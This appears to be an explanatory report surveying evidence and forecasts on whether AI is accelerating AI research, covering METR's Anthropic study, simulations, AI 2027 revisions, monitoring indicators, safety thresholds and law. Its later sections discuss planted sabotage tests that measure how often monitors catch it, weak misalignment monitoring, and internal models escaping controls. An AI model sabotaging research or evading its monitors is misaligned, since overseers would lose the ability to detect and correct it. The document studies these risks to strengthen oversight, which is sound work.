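Published estimates cover the whole range of growth rates in the table. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply growth of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated threefold a year for pre-training alone. In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold a year including post-training, which is above the rate of about sevenfold at which the loop becomes self-sustaining.

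New information from Anthropic makes the higher estimates more plausible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to training records that outsiders don't. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

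This matters because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that added compute does not explain. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI in June 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. That is about 17 points a year, which at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If training compute only doubled each year, efficiency grew about sevenfold, and the loop would be at the threshold. Errors in the public compute figures would also affect the 6.5-point estimate, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the conclusion is to those figures.

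Kaplan's finding does not show that AI produced the algorithmic progress. People could have found most of the improvements by running experiments with large amounts of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The return to research may also be lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, so their estimate of research effort leaves out this spending, which has grown rapidly. Including it would make estimated effort grow faster, which would lower the estimated return unless algorithmic progress had also sped up.

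They consider the second term the hardest to measure. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. It also comes from people using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to a different model.

The third term depends on efficiency and compute being interchangeable, which is doubtful if many algorithms help mainly in larger training runs. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). He guesses that companies measure progress by comparing new methods with those from a few months earlier, when training runs were not much smaller. If so, little of the measured gain would come from growth in scale. Companies have not published the data needed to test this guess.

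Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and staff have reported larger gains with newer models. An average over 16 points would not show such an increase. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 4 per cent, the last eight must each have raised it by about 14 per cent, close to the threshold, to reach a fourfold gain.

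More recent self-reports are higher still. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally put their productivity gain from the latest internal models at about twelvefold. That would be just enough for a self-sustaining loop if those models are 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not if they are 20 points above, which would make the gain per point about 12 per cent. People's estimates of their own productivity have also been badly wrong before.

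### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrived at a similar condition by a different route. He asks whether a small gain in AI capability leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle, much as an epidemic grows or shrinks depending on how many people each patient infects. His reproduction number is

R = χa/σ,

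where a is how strongly better AI could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that makes it through testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1. With invented values of 3 for a, 0.4 for χ and 1 for σ, R is 1.2. If slow code review reduced χ to 0.3, R would fall to 0.9, even though the models were just as capable.

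In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly while R is below 1, or R could pass 1 before anyone noticed a change in pace. The length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small initial gain would take at least 23 months to double, however much research the company did in each cycle.

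Burtsev's model gives a reason to look beyond the one company in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, but every improvement at one also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other, through published research or shared tools. Their combined R is 1.1, so gains would grow across the two companies together. An estimate based on Anthropic alone could leave out this effect. Burtsev's simulations use illustrative numbers, so they cannot show whether R is above 1 today.

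### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google is the clearest case of a company using AI heavily in research without a measured acceleration. In October 2026, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety and security report for that model. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Google also reported that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

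Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times*, in an interview published on 29 November, that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their rapid release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He meant AI that helps researchers with tasks such as designing networks, generating training data and debugging new models, and he did not claim that the loop runs by itself.

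The two statements are compatible. AI could be responsible for a large part of Google's progress without speeding up that progress, if it mainly made up for ideas getting harder to find. The interview also covers a later period than the October report, which could assess only the first of the four Gemini 4 models Google released between 13 October and 18 November. But the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their release dates are weak evidence of how quickly Google's best model is improving.

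The October report is the stronger evidence because it compares measurements over time, while Faisal's account of the interview doesn't measure any change in pace. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google credited "self-improvement loops" with refining Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its smaller models. Smaller models need less computing to modify, so several teams can test changes at once. By October, however, those loops had not produced a significant acceleration across the company. The next few readings of Google's index would show whether that has changed.

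### Breaks in the trend

Anthropic's models do show a break in the trend. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is already accelerating AI progress, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

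METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to measure the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is a large acceleration but short of a sharp jump.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Progress on less well-defined work may therefore have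 changed less.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

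OpenAI has published evidence of a separate break in trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict unfamiliar text after pre-training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures for 13 models and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

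This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Log-perplexity leaves out everything that models learn in post-training, and the same fall could reflect a larger or smaller gain in capability depending on the starting level. The test text also comes from OpenAI's codebase, so the change might be smaller for other kinds of text. A larger training run, better data or a new network design could have caused the break, with or without much help from AI. Even so, the result makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's acceleration as a peculiarity of one company's benchmarks.

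The earlier break in the ECI, in April 2024, shows that progress can speed up when people find a better way to train models, even if AI isn't doing the research. It came ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Epoch AI later tested four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated. On those three, models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at the time.

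### Separating AI from chips, staff and money

METR had access to Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in training runs, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the company's acceleration. Kaplan's figures support this, since several of the new frontier models used less compute than outsiders had assumed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the acceleration to using compute more efficiently. But more compute for experiments can help a company find more efficient methods, so having more chips may still have contributed indirectly.

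Hiring is a less likely explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier companies' staff was already growing two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Hiring at that rate would help maintain the old pace of progress. Hiring could explain a doubling only if Anthropic had hired much faster than before or hired much better researchers.

The effect of money is harder to separate from AI's contribution, because better models earn more and the income pays for chips and staff. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that apparent acceleration comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total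 growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

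For AI to have this effect, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra speed must come from software, which must progress perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, and compute for experiments also grows no faster, labour must speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold speedup. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

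Kwa gives a much lower estimate, that coding agents had raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold by the second quarter of 2026. Under Cotra's assumptions, that would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, at the low end of what METR considers plausible. Newer models may have closed some of the gap since then. If they haven't, either Kwa underestimates how much researchers gain from AI, or METR overestimates how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

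## How fast and how far an acceleration could go

Anthropic's models may be improving about twice as fast as before, but that pace could fade, hold steady or keep rising. The table shows four possible paths with invented numbers. Each figure is the progress made in one calendar year, measured in years at the old pace.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | What would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
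| Brief spurt | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | AI uses up a limited supply of easy improvements |
| Steady faster growth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | AI amplifies the effect of new chips and staff, but the loop cannot sustain itself |
| Sharp jump that levels off | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | The loop sustains itself until software nears its limits |
| Runaway | 2 | 6 | 40 | no limit | The loop sustains itself, and each round takes less and less time |

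All four paths start with the same year, so a twofold acceleration is weak evidence about what comes next.

### The time between generations

In the usual growth equation, software quality can become infinite because every small improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds, and a better system can help only once it is ready. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that a runaway depends on it.

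Suppose every round of improvement takes three months. The first round doubles software quality, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen, so quality improves 1,024-fold in a year. That is faster than exponential growth, but quality is still finite on any given date. Now suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would fit into a year, so quality would become infinite even if each round added only the same fixed amount.

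The rounds also have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If they took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), their lengths would approach zero, but the total time would still grow without limit.

Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but that probably stops helping unless the underlying model improves too. A better pre-training method takes months to show results, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

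He therefore finds it plausible that progress would go through three stages. It would speed up while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a high but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and slow as AI approaches a ceiling. That ceiling could be far below the highest possible intelligence if the available chips, the design of neural networks or a lack of training data stopped progress first.

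Progress could still be dangerously fast without a runaway, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. It would also be hard to tell early on whether a runaway had begun. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, capability would never become infinite, though those first months might look like the start of a runaway.

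### Simulating a software explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to estimate the size of a jump, which Ord's analysis does not do. Its simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

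Three assumptions largely determine the result. The simulation draws each at random from a range, many times over.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

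As software improves, r falls steadily and reaches zero when software hits its limit. In the middle case, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, so progress speeds up slightly and then slows.

At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57 per cent of simulations, and at least ten years of progress did in 18 per cent. The same amounts of progress fit into four months in 41 and 12 per cent of simulations, respectively. Forethought trusts these results only as a rough guide. It concludes that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as today, and possibly ten times, but rules out thirty times without a major new approach to AI.

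The initial speed-up matters most for the one-year results. Forethought assumes that software and chips have each supplied half of recent progress. With no new chips, software therefore has to improve six times as fast to deliver three years of progress in one. The initial speed-up is at least that large in about 60 per cent of draws, and in about 17 per cent it is at least twentyfold, which is enough to deliver ten years of progress in one. The results would be almost the same if progress held its initial pace for the whole year.

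The four-month results depend more on the feedback loop. Three years of progress in four months would require software to improve 18 times as fast, and only 21 per cent of draws start at that pace. In the simulation, 41 per cent of draws achieve this much progress because r starts above 1 in about 60 per cent of draws, so progress often accelerates further.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. One source is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. Forethought also used a formula in which having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Multiplied together, these give about 15 times. Forethought chose 8 as its central estimate, partly because earlier AI systems would already have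 found some of the easy improvements. Even 8 could be too high if experiments limit research more than the formula assumes.

The distance to the limits is even more speculative. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, which would make people 10,000 times more efficient at learning. It adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond human learning, such as better training material and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. If full automation took only 10^26 operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, the gap to human learning would be 100-fold. That would remove about two of the 11 years in the middle case.

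Forethought also tested whether the need to train new models from scratch would change the result, and found that it made little difference. In that version, a company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs as progress accelerates, and the runs can keep getting shorter for as long as the acceleration lasts. But if training has a minimum length, as Ord expects, that limit would slow the fastest simulations most.

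### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known description of a sharp jump is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In its *Takeoff Forecast*, a fictional company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. This AI does the work of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every intellectual task, follows within months.

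In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in AI 2027 matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. They were not the team's central forecast, and Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

For each step towards superintelligence, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI, then how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need four years and AI made them eight times as fast, the step would take six months. The speed-up rises along the way, so later steps can take less time even if they are harder.

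*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the team's December revision, moved the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later, to late 2031. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The new one accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for experiments that need compute.

The revision also lowered the estimated chance of an extreme jump. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 30 per cent less time than the last. In the new one, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last in the middle case, though doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. Growth in compute and better coding could still speed up progress. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding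 and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

The expected dates have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, the project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

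That update also extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain would take about 21 months to rise from 1 to 19. But if the current speed-up were 1.04 times, roughly the lowest value he considers plausible, full automation would take 44 months. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the current speed-up, which researchers have struggled to measure.

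Extrapolations of revenue and of the time horizon gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project finds this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The update accounts for the time needed to train models, which makes the fastest jumps less likely. The past year's evidence has thus moved the expected start of a jump earlier but has not made an extreme jump more likely.

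### Why a jump could be partial

AI might speed up only some kinds of algorithmic improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feedback loop that can sustain itself today may not always be able to, because elasticities change as inputs become scarce.

Suppose quick-to-test improvements, such as faster kernels, could provide three years of ordinary progress, and agents find them all in six months. AI progress would be six times as fast as usual for those six months. After that, further progress would depend on slower work, such as inventing new network designs, much as agents in the NanoGPT speedrun came to depend on new human ideas.

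Capability could also surge on tasks whose answers software can check, while changing little on other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models' time horizon on such software tasks seems about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be only about four times as long.

Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that is better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, and performance may plateau on tasks where it can't. Some measures of ability could still become infinite. For example, if an AI's success rate on a set of routine tasks rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the average time between failures grows tenfold. At 100 per cent it is infinite, but the AI may still be poor at everything outside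 those tasks. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite without the AI being good at everything.

The loop depends on AI getting better at finding algorithms, so slower progress in fields such as law or medicine would not necessarily stop it. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find ways around the remaining weaknesses soon after research accelerates. That is possible, but they would have to work out how to train AI without reliable checks while still limited by the same problem.

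### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. The constraint participants named most often was compute. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate.

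In interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in the field, and some participants noted that companies have investors to impress and attract people who are already optimistic. The interviews are better evidence of how opinion divides than of how many researchers hold each view, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part and ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

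METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. It asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

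The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI would beat people at open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' estimate hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. They thought the pace was more likely than not to triple if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

That conditional answer is close to the 57 per cent in Forethought's simulation, which also starts from full automation. The survey's 20 per cent is lower partly because full automation might not arrive in time. For example, if full automation had a one-in-three chance of arriving early enough, and the pace then had a 60 per cent chance of tripling, the overall chance would be 20 per cent. But the survey was small, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and it predates the acceleration at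 Anthropic.

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, there will be an AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he relies mainly on public evidence, such as benchmarks of coding, replicating papers and training models. He argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, so AI may not need radical new ideas to automate it. His forecast covers the first premise of the argument for a sharp jump, but not whether progress would then accelerate.

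Clark wrote in spring 2026 that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and he found it mildly discouraging that there was no more recent equivalent to AlphaGo's Move 37. That autumn's mathematical discoveries have weakened this doubt. But other experts, including Jeff Clune, expect full automation later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also gives a later date, and does not model what would happen after that.

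### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics accept that AI will do most of the research but doubt that it will find much more than people would have. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* presents this view, using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency at a leading company rises fourfold a year. If people have already been finding most of the practical gains, ten times as many researchers might increase the yearly rise only to eightfold, or to 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software would then progress 1.5 or 1.13 times as fast as it does now. Even a 40-fold yearly rise, which the newsletter describes as unlikely, would mean progress about 2.7 times as fast.

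This view rejects the third premise, that each round adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Similarly, according to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of software progress, which is closer to a short burst than a sharp jump.

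The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement loses some of its potential gain at each step. Suppose a gain passes through five steps: an agent proposes a change, tests it, confirms it at full scale, combines it with other changes and trains the next model. If 80 per cent of the gain survives each step, about a third reaches the next model. A loop that would otherwise turn one unit of progress into 1.5 units would then produce about 0.5, so the gains would shrink with each round.

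Lambert's argument also contradicts the third premise, because AI can do useful research at every step and still not improve the next round enough for the loop to accelerate. The argument's weakness is that the losses may not stay the same. Better agents could propose fewer bad changes, and automated reviewers already catch some bugs that people miss. For the loop to accelerate, AI would have to reduce these losses faster than new ones appear.

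In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on capability. A hospital with a much better model would still have to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

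This argument disputes the further assumption that a jump in capability would quickly transform society, but it rejects none of the four premises. Kapoor and his co-authors do cast doubt on the first premise when they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the most important research decisions are open-ended, AI can't yet do all the work of AI research.

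The organizational argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, which have good reasons to change slowly. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model for research months before they release it. Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker with a model that can break into computers doesn't have to wait for other organizations to adopt it.

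## Monitoring the loop and slowing it on purpose

A brief spurt and a runaway can look the same for their first year. To tell them apart sooner, people need data on how much research AI does and whether the models improve faster as a result, but companies keep most of this data private. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The table lists those most directly relevant to whether an acceleration has begun.

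| Indicator | Possible sign of acceleration | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Staff spend more time directing and checking agents, and less on experiments | Companies | Agents may do extra work of little value |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The compute needed for a fixed score falls faster | Companies, though outsiders can estimate it | Larger training runs can raise it too |
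| Spending on staff, experiments and running models | More of the budget goes on running agents | Companies, though outsiders can make rough estimates | Salaries and chip prices also change the split |
| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people for the same work | Companies, and partly LinkedIn | Hiring may rise until AI can do the last tasks |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt AI's advice on which projects get chips | Companies | Staff may understate it |

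To measure the share of research that AI does, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers spend their day. Someone who used to write code for six hours a day and now spends five reading agents' output has handed over a lot of work. But the software wouldn't record thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to the surveillance.

Algorithmic efficiency measures software progress more directly, but it does not capture the best performance a company can reach. A company might halve the compute needed to score 50 per cent on a test while its top score stays at 75 per cent. Measuring efficiency accurately may also require training extra models that the company will never use.

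Spending data can show automation early. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between paying people, running experiments and running AI researchers, because economists need that split to estimate r.

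The indicators are more useful together. If a company triples its spending on agents but its algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the agents are probably just making up for ideas getting harder to find. If the doubling time falls to 3.4 months while training runs and hiring grow no faster than before, AI is a much more likely cause of the speedup.

Several of the 14 indicators concern oversight. A company can instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and count how often its monitors notice. It can also log real incidents. Suppose the monitors catch 90 per cent of the planted attempts and the log lists nine real ones, so about ten probably happened. A year later the log lists six, but the monitors now catch 30 per cent of planted attempts, which implies about 20 real ones. Recorded incidents have fallen by a third even though the estimated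 total has doubled. These estimates assume that real sabotage is as easy to spot as the planted kind.

Companies have reasons to keep much of this private, since spending and decision records reveal their strategy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals.

### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

An indicator can help slow AI research only if someone has decided beforehand which values call for action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies publishing such figures, including Anthropic, have not proposed values that would trigger limits. Their safety frameworks do set thresholds for AI research, but in broader terms.

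Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, and the company compares its own acceleration with a factor of two. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

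The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies when AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, though the framework gives no figure. The other applies when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic's factor of two is the most useful of these as an early warning. OpenAI's fivefold test confirms an acceleration only after it has lasted for months, and three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI could act sooner if it could recognize a superhuman research scientist, but there is no agreed test for one. Google's acceleration level, like OpenAI's fivefold test, describes an acceleration that has already happened.

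A precise number is less useful when the company that chose it also does the measuring. Anthropic publicly reported that its acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

### What the law requires for internal models

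California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

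New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An internal model that escapes its controls could trigger a report in either state, but a company could automate most of its research without having an incident to report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks during development as well as after release, and they must consider a model's ability to automate AI research, among other capabilities. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so a model used only for internal research may fall outside them.

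Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that these frameworks either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Kaplan found that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so definitions that set a training compute threshold at that level can also miss the models that matter most.

Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear plants. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend considering both, mainly for companies whose models are best at AI research. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

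A national law could still leave less oversight than the states now provide. In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an outside reviewer, has examined Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May 2026, it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

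*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

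Limited capabilities are a poor basis for reassurance if the loop is speeding up, because the loop would remove those limits. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November study of the pace of research. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside that study, METR staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, by then it had made progress that would have taken more than seven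 months at the old pace. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company also provided computers and office space and cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses. Anthropic can still withhold the evidence behind those analyses. It told METR that its redactions in the November study removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The data that would best show outsiders how fast a company is moving may therefore help its rivals catch up.

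### Checks that slow each round

Companies already slow the loop whenever they check their own work. How much a check slows it depends on how long the rest of the round takes. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, spending two weeks approving each new model adds about 10 per cent to the doubling time. If it doubles every half month, the same two weeks make each doubling take nearly twice as long. A check that staff barely notice today could become the slowest part of a fast loop, and the company would then have a strong incentive to shorten the check.

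Human code review already works this way at Anthropic. The company could keep the same level of human scrutiny by hiring more reviewers, but hiring takes time.

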